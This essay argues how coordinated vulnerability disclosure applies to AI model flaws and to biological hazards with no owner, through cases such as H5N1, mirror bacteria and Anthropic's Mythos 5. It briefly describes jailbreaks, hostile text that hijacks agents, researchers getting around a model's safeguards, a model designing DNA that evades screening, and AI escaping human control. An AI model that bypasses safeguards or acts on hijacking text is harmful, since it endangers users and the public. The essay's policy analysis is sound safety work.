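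The Dutch government's first disclosure guideline suggested waiting 60 days before disclosing software flaws and six months for hardware flaws, according to Virus Bulletin's *Dutch disclosure guidelines* (2013). The country's National Cyber Security Centre kept both periods in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure: The Guideline* (2017). The 2017 guideline also lets an organisation treat a flaw as an "accepted risk" if a repair is impossible, too difficult or too expensive, possibly after consulting the finder. That makes sense when the organisation would suffer the loss, but a hotel that accepts the risk of copied room keys is partly accepting it on behalf of its guests.

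### Why a developer cannot prove a model flaw is gone

Many AI models are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's computers and customers use them over the internet. If a researcher finds a way to get forbidden help from a hosted model, the developer can retrain it to refuse, or add a filter that blocks suspicious requests and answers. The developer can also watch for further attempts and suspend accounts. Any improvement reaches every customer at once, so there is almost no patch gap, the delay between the release of an update and its installation by users.

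But the developer can seldom be sure the improvement is complete. The email program had a single line of code to correct, whereas a model's answers are determined by billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Retraining adjusts these weights using a limited set of examples, and people can phrase the same request in endless other ways. A stricter filter will catch more of them, but it will also block more legitimate questions from vaccine researchers.

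Testing can't show that retraining has completely removed a flaw. Suppose testers draw 3,000 harmful requests at random from a large collection, and the retrained model refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests from that collection. If customers sent 100,000 similar requests a month, up to about 100 might still succeed. This limit doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who won't choose requests at random and will keep changing them until one works.

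This makes it hard to say when a disclosure deadline has been met. A finder and a developer could agree on a measurable target, such as reducing a method's success rate from 40% of attempts to below 1%. The developer would then have a clear task and the finder could check the result, although meeting the target would not mean the flaw was fixed.

### Released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them or change how they behave. It can release an improved version, but nobody has to install it.

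Most people who put off patching the email program were potential victims, and persuading them to update would make them safer. But someone who keeps an old version of a downloaded model may want to misuse it, and releasing a better version won't stop him. Some people may also retrain their copies to remove any safeguards the developer built in. GLM 5.3, the downloadable model that developed attacks on several releases of Firefox, will keep that ability on every computer that holds a copy, whatever its developer does with later models.

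A private warning is most useful before the developer releases a model's weights, while it can still delay the release, retrain the model or offer it only as a hosted service. Afterwards, the warning can help the developer with its next model. Companies that run the released model for their customers can add filters, and websites that distribute the weights can stop offering them. These measures may inconvenience casual misusers, but they won't stop anyone who already has the files.

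### Warnings between developers

Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers who find a flaw in one model often find it in others. This is unsurprising, since developers train their models by similar methods on overlapping data. Longpre and Appel complain that researchers often report such a flaw to only one developer, leaving the other affected firms uninformed.

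Suppose five hosted models will all give dangerous help to someone who asks in a certain way. If one developer blocks the method, its customers notice nothing and the attacker moves to one of the other four. The public is not much safer until all five have acted. In the SNMP case, each vendor's patch at least protected that vendor's own customers.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued in 2023 that developers needed a way to tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them, and proposed a process modelled on CVD. Anthropic said it was testing the process with other AI companies and promised to share what it learned with them and with governments. It also admitted that nobody yet knew what good practice would look like.

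The proposal takes the private warning from coordinated vulnerability disclosure but sets no deadline for making a weakness public. A developer that warns its rivals has little reason to publish a weakness that its own model may share. The warning also saves rivals research that the developer paid for. The developer might still warn them because it expects useful warnings in return, or because a disaster involving any company's model would bring regulation on them all.

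In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members were then six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement gives engineers at competing firms a recognised way to warn each other, which is useful when a flaw affects several models. But the sharing is private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much happens or whether anyone acts on it. Warnings also may not reach developers outside the group, such as DeepSeek in China, whose models anyone can download.

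*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, makes a broader proposal that covers independent researchers. These researchers usually have no contract with the developer and may break its terms of service just by testing a model. The paper calls on developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and to accept reports about safety as well as security.

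The researchers would file a standard report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy the flaw violates and, where the problem is the model's output, state how often the model gives bad answers. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to everyone who might need it, including other developers, companies that build products on the model, websites that distribute it and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time.

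A central body would save researchers from guessing which of a hundred products contain the same model. Setting a disclosure date would be harder, because a developer that can only reduce a flaw can always ask for another month, and the body would need some standard for refusing. Some of the proposal's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. The co-authors' employers include HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell flaw-reporting services, and Longpre and Appel recommend both. The lack of legal protection is still a real obstacle.

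### What OpenAI accepts in 2026

Developers have begun to accept some of these reports. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting ways to abuse its products even when the problem isn't a conventional security vulnerability. One category is hostile text that takes control of a customer's AI agent (a system that can browse the web or act in someone's accounts) and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The program also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways to evade account bans.

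A report to OpenAI about a hijacked agent qualifies only if the method works at least half the time. This rule spares staff from investigating accidents they can't reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous methods. If hostile text hijacks one agent in three, an attacker who sends it to 300 agents will hijack about 100.

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its developer trained it to withhold. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, including some on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers have to apply to join. It may still reward reports about other flaws, case by case, if they show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

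The public programme therefore favours flaws with a definite fix. The reason is practical, since anyone can get a chatbot to be rude, and thousands of such reports would overwhelm OpenAI's staff as AI-written reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers. But a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak while no campaign is running cannot count on a reward. The programme is a step towards the broader scope that Longpre and Appel wanted, but it leaves out many of the flaws that are hardest to fix.

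It is less clear how many reported flaws OpenAI repairs. Its announcement has no results because it launched the programme, and it doesn't promise to publish any. For open-source software, maintainers and outside finders have let the public compare reports with repairs, though the counts are imperfect. A similar count for models would have to include how much each change reduced the rate at which a flaw can be exploited, since it would often be untrue to call the flaw "patched".

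### When publication lets people protect themselves

A defender of CVD could reply that security researchers have dealt with unpatchable flaws for decades. If the owner can't repair the product, the finder publishes anyway, and users switch products or add their own protection. Blaze and the Nijmegen group both published in such cases, as did CERT/CC when it advised people to change browsers.

The reply depends on whether the people at risk can act on the news:

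| Flaw | Who is at risk | What they can do once they know |
|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks in a firm's own building | The firm | Change the locks or divide them into smaller systems |
| Master-keyed locks in a dormitory | The students | Complain to the management or move out |
| Mifare Classic access cards | The organisation that uses them | Add guards and PINs, then replace the cards |
| An AI agent that hostile text can hijack | The agent's user | Keep it away from sensitive accounts or choose another agent |
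| A model that helps someone make a weapon | Anyone | Very little |

Ordinary CVD works well for the hijacked agent. The developer gets time to reduce the flaw, and publication then lets customers decide whether they trust the product with their email. Customers who leave give the developer a commercial reason to improve the product.

In the last case, the people at risk may never have used the model, so cancelling a subscription would not protect them. The customers who could cancel may be happy with the product. But an attacker can switch models easily, and could use a published comparison to decide which one to choose.

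Publication can still help people who have no alternative, by putting pressure on someone who has power over the owner. Dutch passengers could hardly avoid the transport card, but members of Parliament repeatedly questioned the responsible minister, and she made Trans Link Systems draw up a plan to replace it. This pressure began months before the paper came out. Parliament needed to know that the card was broken and that experts had confirmed it, but it did not need the details of the encryption.

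AI developers and outside researchers could divide their warnings in the same way. They could tell every affected developer how the method works, and tell the public only that it exists, what kind of harm it concerns, and how often it succeeded before and after the developers responded. For a hosted model, they could safely name the product once the developer had greatly reduced the flaw. Naming a downloadable model is riskier no matter how long they wait, because vulnerable copies will still be available.

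Withholding the method indefinitely makes claims about a hazard harder to check, and an owner could use secrecy to hide a poor repair. The Mifare case suggests that letting outside experts check the method privately can partly solve this problem. On 8 March 2008, the day after researchers in Nijmegen copied their first card, two government cryptographers visited them, watched the attack and confirmed that it worked, seven months before anyone published the details.

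## Hazards that have no owner

NXP could not repair its cards, but it could sell better ones, and an AI developer can retrain a hosted model. Other hazards have no owner who can take even these steps, because nobody controls their source well enough to remove them. A finder can still warn people, but she cannot ask anyone for a repair, so there is no obvious moment when publishing the details becomes safe.

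### Why an owner may be missing

Sometimes nobody controls the source of a hazard. Instructions for making a pathogen may exist in journals, in databases and in the memories of people who have worked with it. A journal could withdraw an article but couldn't retrieve the copies. An AI developer can stop its own model from explaining the article, but not a competitor's model or one that people have already downloaded.

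In other cases a remedy exists, but millions of people would each have to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This worked because people accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. An employee could defeat the trick by hanging up and calling back on a number they already had, but everyone who handles money would have to do this every time, even when the boss sounded angry. If the maker of one voice-cloning program refused to copy strangers' voices, criminals could use another.

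A few hazards have no known adequate remedy, and mirror bacteria are one example. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the reversed forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warn that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. Nobody has made one, and the group thinks the ability to do so is probably at least a decade away. Mirror-image antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could spread countermeasures widely enough to stop the bacteria in soil, water and wildlife.

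The table applies the six conditions for warning an owner first.

| Condition | How to make a pathogen | Voice-cloning fraud | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard has an identifiable owner | No | No | No |
| The owner can remove it in a foreseeable time | No | No | No |
| The information stays out of hostile hands | Uncertain | No, criminals already use it | The idea is public, but nobody can use it yet |
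| The fix reaches the people exposed | Only if there is a vaccine or drug | Slowly, one person at a time | No |
| The prospect of publication moves the owner | There is no owner to move | Only banks and toolmakers, a little | No owner, but scientists and funders may act |
| People kept waiting could not have protected themselves | Mostly true | False | True |

The last row matters most for voice cloning. Employees can start calling back as soon as they hear of the fraud, and criminals already know the method, so there is little reason for a private period. With a pathogen, the public can do little with the news, while an attacker may still lack the details.

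A disclosure deadline does not help with a dangerous pathogen. Suppose a biologist discovers how to make a virus resist its vaccine and tells health officials that she will publish in 90 days. The threat would frighten them, but they have no product to fix and no competitor to lose customers to. If no new vaccine was ready by day 90, she would have to break her word or give attackers the method. Publishing might cause the harm sooner without speeding up a remedy.

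### Secrecy without a patch

The earlier rediscovery calculation assumed that a fix would eventually arrive. If other people find a hazard at a constant rate of *r* per day, an attacker who depends on rediscovery waits 1/*r* days on average. If no fix is coming, publishing the details today eliminates that whole delay.

At the rate that RAND's figures imply, 1/*r* is about 17 years, but 90 days of silence followed by full publication would keep the details from attackers for only 89 days on average. At the much higher rate assumed for software in 2026, permanent silence would keep them from attackers for about 61 days, and a 90-day deadline for about 47. A deadline therefore gives up nearly all the benefit of secrecy when rediscovery is slow. Fast rediscovery leaves little benefit to lose, but it also gives defenders little time to prepare. For the finder, deciding whether to publish the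 details at all matters much more than deciding how many days to wait.

Neither rate should be used for biology. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that software flaws are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, because there is a constant supply of flaws. Anyone with a laptop can look for one, whereas a virologist may need a secure laboratory and months of work. This suggests that biological discoveries are repeated more slowly, but scientists also build on the same published results, so several may reach the same finding at about the same time. Two influenza laboratories did so in 2011 through different experiments. AI models may make this more common. According to Anthropic, its Mythos 5 model proposed a new mechanism for a bacterial protein, and a laboratory independently studying the same problem supported the idea. Nobody appears to have measured *r* for dangerous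 biological ideas.

Knowing an idea is also different from being able to use it. A thief can run an exploit within minutes of reading it, but someone who reads how to alter a virus still has to do the lab work, and most people would fail at it. The time between discovery and attack is therefore longer than 1/*r*, by an amount that depends on the attacker's skill.

The delay also does little good if nobody uses it. Seventeen years might be enough to develop a drug, but only if somebody tells the people who could develop it. The finder has to weigh the protection each extra person could provide against the chance that this person leaks the secret.

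### When publication helps defenders

AI researchers borrowed the norms of computer security before they had worked this out. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model built to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University made and released a copy of GPT-2. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

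Shevlane and Dafoe thought the argument relied too heavily on the example of software. Delaying disclosure by a month makes sense when a programmer needs a month to write a patch. But nobody was writing a patch for people's tendency to believe fluent text, so there was no repair time on which to base the delay.

They propose asking how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders could do without it. Attackers gain little if they can't use the knowledge, or if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply an idea but not enough to discover it. A state weapons laboratory may be above this zone, an untrained person below it, and a competent graduate student in it. Who benefits also depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled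 people, finished code helps those who could not have written it, and a trained model helps those who could not have paid to train one.

The value of disclosure to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will start working on it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. Software flaws score well on all of these. Uranium enrichment scores badly, because knowing how a centrifuge is designed does not help anyone build a better bunker. Automatic detection of AI-written text is a defence, but it can also help attackers. In the Grover study, removing the articles that the detector recognised left ones that were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

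If publishing a hazard multiplies the chance of an attack by *a* and lets defenders prevent a fraction *b* of the damage, expected damage changes by a factor of *a*(1 − *b*). Publication therefore reduces expected damage only if *a*(1 − *b*) is below 1. If publishing triples the chance of an attack, defenders have to prevent more than two-thirds of the damage, which is possible with a patch that nearly everyone installs. For cloned voices, *a* is close to 1 because criminals already know the trick, so even a warning that prevents a tenth of the losses is worth giving. For a pathogen with no vaccine, *b* may be close to zero for years.

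Researchers often say that publishing their own paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want to rule out this excuse, since everyone in the field could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for people who read the same journals and can agree on a rule. But such a rule doesn't stop an attacker who will find the method anyway, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework accounts for that possibility.

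Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They set aside the wider benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm. They also wrote when an attacker had to supply most of the skill himself. A person who couldn't have followed a virology paper in 2020 may now find a model that explains it, so the Goldilocks zone includes less skilled people than it did. Some papers that were safe to publish then may no longer be.

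### Information hazards in biology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) names several ways in which spreading true information can lead to harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. So can a general idea without any data, and so can drawing attention to the potent idea among many published ones. A finder who removes the sequence from her paper has addressed only the data hazard.

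*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of attention to biological weapons encouraging their development. When Western powers publicly renounced the weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that they were useful and began developing its own. Al-Qaeda later started a biological programme because of American worries about bioterrorism. If these accounts are correct, even a warning with no technical content can give an attacker the idea of pursuing a weapon.

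Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's approval, they withheld its genetic sequence until somebody developed an antitoxin. Coordinated disclosure also keeps details private until there is a fix, but here the people who might have produced the fix needed the sequence. The secrecy mostly delayed the correction of a mistake. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked.

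The mousepox case is harder to judge. In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to control mouse numbers added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Smallpox is a close relative, so the same change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Some critics thought the paper only helped people who wanted to use smallpox as a weapon. Others thought it helped defenders by showing that a vaccine would not be enough and prompting work on drugs. Another group at the same institution said the result was predictable, in which case a capable attacker would have learned less from the paper than it seemed.

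Lewis and colleagues conclude that neither openness nor secrecy is safe in itself. They want scientists to anticipate hazards before starting the work and then release information in whatever way most disadvantages attackers. An easily discovered fact can be shared widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. Publicising even an easy idea is risky if the attackers are many and unsophisticated, since most of them would never have thought of it. When an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous one to publish. The reasons for disclosure must also be stronger when the worst plausible outcome is more severe. That outcome was a terror weapon for the toxin, where wider disclosure was probably justified, and a threat to civilisation for altered smallpox.

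### Four disclosures compared

| Disclosure | Who heard first | What stayed private | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza, 2011–12 | Scientists at a conference | The full papers, for some months | A research moratorium, then publication |
| AI-designed toxic molecules, 2022 | Arms-control specialists | The new molecules | A published warning and calls for controlled access |
| Mirror bacteria, December 2024 | The authors, some of whom had hoped to make them | Little | Known projects stopped |
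| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Outside testers | The attack plans, and the model's full abilities in biology | Access for vetted biologists |

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread reliably between humans. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made it contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. A US advisory board on biosecurity recommended against publishing the papers as they stood, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls. Influenza researchers halted these experiments while governments and the World Health Organization discussed what to do. Both papers came out in 2012, Kawaoka's in *Nature* and Fouchier's in *Science*.

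By the time anyone asked whether to keep the method secret, the work was finished and hundreds of people knew what it had achieved. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to what it is meant to hide, and this attempt made headlines. The papers had a defensive use, because scientists who monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in the wild. But those scientists needed a list of mutations more than a description of how to produce the virus, and it might have been possible to give them the list without the method.

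The second case began with a drug-design program. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, normally had the program avoid molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons control, they had it favor such molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some it predicted to be more toxic than VX. They and two co-authors from other institutions published the experiment in 2022 but withheld the new molecules. Nobody made or tested them, so some may be harmless or impossible to produce.

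This case shows the limits of withholding data. The idea of reversing the score can be stated in one sentence, and similar software was freely available. An experienced chemist could have repeated the work, though he would still have had to make the chemical. There was also nothing to patch, since the feature that made the software dangerous also made it useful for finding safe drugs. The group suggested controlling access to such models and creating a hotline for reporting misuse. These proposals might reduce the hazard, but nobody could have carried them out by a disclosure deadline.

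Adamala and colleagues warned about mirror bacteria almost entirely in public. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts that they published a short article in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages, and that the *New York Times* covered the story the same day. But the people best placed to stop the work had already heard the argument, because some of them had helped to make it. The 38 authors included scientists who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

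The scientists who warned about mirror life asked others to look for errors in their work. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who gave the warning, told Noema that unfortunately nobody had shown they were wrong. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They can't know about secret work, but none of the other three warnings achieved as much.

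The warning succeeded because the hazard did not exist yet. Nobody could have used the report to attack anyone in 2024, and researchers and funders could give up a distant goal without losing much. A public warning about an existing pathogen would have had neither advantage. Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse the work and governments to consider monitoring purchases of the necessary ingredients. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make useful medicines. The result may not last. More than a year later, a co-author asked in Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* how anyone could control research in dozens of laboratories around the world.

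### What Anthropic said about Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for vetted users, has some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) measures the model against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but with much less confidence than for earlier models, and said that the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

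The strongest evidence came from an exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a plan using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and because they all used the model, the exercise doesn't show how those without a specialist would have done on their own.

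Tests of harmful uses gave more mixed results. Five teams that drew up catastrophic attacks with the model's help all chose the same class of biological agent, and every plan had critical gaps. The model was poor at open-ended invention and often carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. In a test of evading DNA screening, it designed genetic material for two of ten pathogens that appeared workable and got past at least one screening method. Nobody made the designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not confirm that they would work.

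Anthropic did not publish the plans or name the class of agent. It also withheld part of the model's ability by having Fable 5 pass most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, though it planned to let a small group of biologists use Fable 5 without that restriction. Outside contractors and experts saw the dangerous results before the public did. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But testing safeguards is different from being warned about a biological hazard, and neither body could have removed the hazard.

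The government's best-known response, its export-control order of 12 June, concerned a different issue. It came after Amazon researchers discovered that they could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. Anthropic later offered the government more early access to models that could affect national security. In September it released an improved version, Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model shows that the biology safeguards stayed in place.

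It isn't clear what most readers could have done with the June announcement. Hospitals learned that the danger had grown but not which disease to prepare for. Competing developers learned that their own models might soon have similar abilities, which could help them prepare safeguards. Hostile governments learned that the model was worth stealing, and that a determined state might have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. Drawing their attention to this is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The announcement gave the public a reason to supervise Anthropic but no way to protect themselves. It was still worth making, since outsiders can't judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate if they don't know what it is guarding.

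### Whether some defender can stand in for the owner

Someone can do something about almost any hazard. For a biological hazard, vaccine makers can start on a new vaccine, suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, and health agencies can stockpile drugs and watch for the first cases. A supporter of CVD could treat these defenders as the hazard's joint owner. The finder would warn them privately, agree on a date with them, and publish once they had done what they could. Their measures might not remove the hazard completely, but a software patch seldom does either, because some people never install it.

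A hazard that seems to have no owner probably still has someone who can act on a warning. The makers of DNA screening software did not control the AI tools used to disguise ricin, but they were the right people to tell first. Suppliers of mirror-image molecules could watch for customers who seemed to be collecting parts for a mirror bacterium, and funders could refuse to pay for work on building one.

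The rest of the norm is harder to restore. A software company hurries to fix a flaw because it sold the product and publication will embarrass it. A vaccine maker did nothing wrong, so publication would not embarrass it, and it may have no customers for a vaccine against a disease that nobody has caught. Only a government or a charity is likely to pay for one, so the finder needs to persuade one of them to fund it, and setting a deadline for publication is a poor way to do that.

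Publication may also never become safe. Suppose that after five years the defenders can prevent 60% of the deaths from an engineered virus. If publishing the method would triple the chance of an attack without changing that protection, it would triple the expected deaths. The preparations have reduced the harm, but they have not made the details harmless, as a fully installed patch would. Publishing would make sense only if it brought in enough new defenders to offset the extra attacks.

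Sharing the details with many partial defenders also means that many more people have access to them. This is less of a problem if each defender gets only what it needs. A DNA supplier needs to recognise the dangerous sequence, a hospital needs to know the symptoms, and a drug company needs to know what part of the virus to attack. None of them needs the complete method. So the finder should still warn privately first, and defenders can still do much of what an owner would have done, but the finder can no longer promise to publish the details at the end.

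### A virus that nobody can treat

Imagine a company's model is helping to design a vaccine and works out how a common virus could change so that existing vaccines fail. No known drug would stop the altered virus. Three virologists check the model's reasoning and think it is probably right, but they could only be certain by making the virus.

The company can stop its model from repeating the answer, but it can't make the three virologists forget it or prevent another model from finding it. Nobody would work on a drug if the company said nothing. If it published, the method would help anyone skilled enough to make the virus, and people still couldn't protect themselves because their vaccines don't stop it.

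A middle course is to tell a few drug researchers in confidence. Suppose that other people would find the method after ten years on average, and that a small group could develop a drug in six. The chance that somebody else finds the method before the drug is ready is 45%. If twice as many researchers could finish in three years, the chance falls to 26%. The larger group is better if the chance that the added researchers leak the method is less than about one in four. These numbers are invented, and the company would not know the real ones.

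If no drug is possible, the researchers' extra time is of no use and their knowledge only adds risk. The company might then do better to tell DNA suppliers, who could block orders for the altered genes, preferably through encrypted screening like SecureDNA's. But the company cannot know at the start whether a drug is possible. The botulinum case also suggests that the virologists may be wrong about how dangerous the virus is, and checking this would mean showing the reasoning to more people.

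Other laboratories would learn what to look for even from a bare announcement that a common virus is one change away from defeating its vaccine. Yet the public would bear the risk and would probably have to pay for the drug. A company that profits from the model should not decide alone how long to keep the finding secret, but each person it consults could leak it.

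## Warning defenders through a coordinator

A company whose model has found a way around a vaccine has no owner to warn, and it may not know which drug researchers, DNA suppliers and health officials could help. It could instead tell one trusted office that does know. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988, but it can usually find an owner to pass the report to. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research to describe how such an office might handle reports of dangerous abilities in AI models.

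A dual-use capability is an ability that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. Examples are helping untrained people make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and escaping human control. Many interviewees thought such definitions were too vague. A company that can't tell what counts may report everything to avoid blame, or report too little because it doubts the law will protect it.

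### From finder to defender

The finder may be a developer's own employee, an outside tester, a government tester or an independent researcher. She files a standard report that identifies the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. She leaves out the model's design and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a rival model. An independent researcher reports to both the developer and the coordinator.

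The coordinator would be an office of the US government. Its staff would check what kind of hazard each report describes, set aside weak reports and send the rest to the right agency. O'Brien and colleagues budget for 15 employees and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle more than one a week. They made this estimate in 2024, before AI systems were sending maintainers thousands of software reports.

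Each type of hazard would have a working group under a lead agency. The Department of Health and Human Services would probably lead on biological weapons, and the cybersecurity agency CISA on hacking. No agency is responsible for AI systems that escape control, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself. Reports of the most serious threats would go to the president and the National Security Council.

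The working group brings in the defenders, and the developer is now one of several. The developer can restrict the model or delay its release, a cloud company can refuse to run the model, and DNA suppliers can improve their screening.

The plan keeps CVD's private first report and its coordinator, and adapts a method that CISA uses to decide which software flaws need action first. It drops the repair that normally ends the process, and with it the deadline for public disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues still want time limits for developers to report, and point to a US law that gives companies 72 hours to report serious cyber incidents. They set no date for telling the public, and mainly want to delay publication so that defenders have as long as possible to prepare.

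Warning defenders privately through a coordinator works only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once anyone can download a comparable model and people know what it can do, the private period is over, even if nobody has published the original report.

### A virus-design tool, step by step

One of the proposal's two hypothetical cases concerns an AI tool that designs viruses. With each new version, more of its designs are likely to work. Biosecurity researchers test the latest version before release and get it to design dangerous pathogens by retraining it and adding other software. Some of the proteins it designs do not resemble known ones, so DNA screening would probably miss them. Forecasts suggest that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months and that somebody might release one publicly.

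The researchers report their finding to the developer, which has a legal duty to tell the coordinator. If the developer does not, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves as protected whistleblowers. The coordinator sends the report to the biological working group, which tests the finding in a military laboratory and works out which kinds of pathogen the tool could produce.

The group then asks the developer to limit the tool to people with a recognised institution and a good reason to use it. It works with DNA companies on screening that doesn't rely on similarity to known pathogens. It may also ask that every design come with a signed certificate recording what the user asked the tool to do, so that a DNA company could see if a customer had requested a more contagious virus. Meanwhile, a federal agency that funds medical countermeasures tries using the tool to design vaccines.

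Better screening is probably the most valuable of these measures because it works whichever tool produced the design. Restricting the first tool helps only for the 6 to 12 months until others have a similar one. The certificate doesn't stop anyone who uses a different tool unless suppliers refuse every order that lacks a certificate, which would also turn away biologists who design by hand.

The laboratory test is harder to justify. Microsoft's Paraphrase team avoided such a test because it was dangerous. A government laboratory is more secure, but other countries might suspect it of developing weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving other governments credible signs that the work is peaceful, much as members of the biological weapons treaty already report on their advanced laboratories.

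The Paraphrase team managed much of this without a coordinator because Eric Horvitz could call the heads of the largest DNA companies. A graduate student with the same finding could not reach them that way, so she would benefit most from having a single office to call. But at the end of the hypothetical case, the agencies are still monitoring the tool and the public has not heard of it.

### A classified exchange

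*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would also send secret government information to AI companies. Hersman, now at the research organisation GovAI, used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

Suppose a developer notices several accounts asking its model about the same rare toxin. Its staff can't tell whether they are dealing with students or a weapons programme. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign laboratory wants that toxin but not that the laboratory's scientists are using the model. Neither can judge the danger alone, and Hersman thinks existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and security-cleared staff to combine what the two know.

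Companies would report to the centre suspicious patterns of use, high-risk questions and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Regulators and police could not use this material to punish the companies, and companies acting in good faith would get some protection from liability. The centre would stay out of foreign spying and domestic policing.

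| | O'Brien and colleagues, 2024 | Hersman, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main flow of information | From finders to defenders | Both ways |
| Developers' participation | Required by law, if Congress agrees | Encouraged by legal protection |
| First subject | All dual-use capabilities | Biological risk |
| Who governs it | A government office | Government and companies together |
| Date for publication | None | None, but secrecy levels fall over time |

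She would start with biology because, unlike computer security, it has no channels for sharing warnings. She also cites a 2025 test in which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

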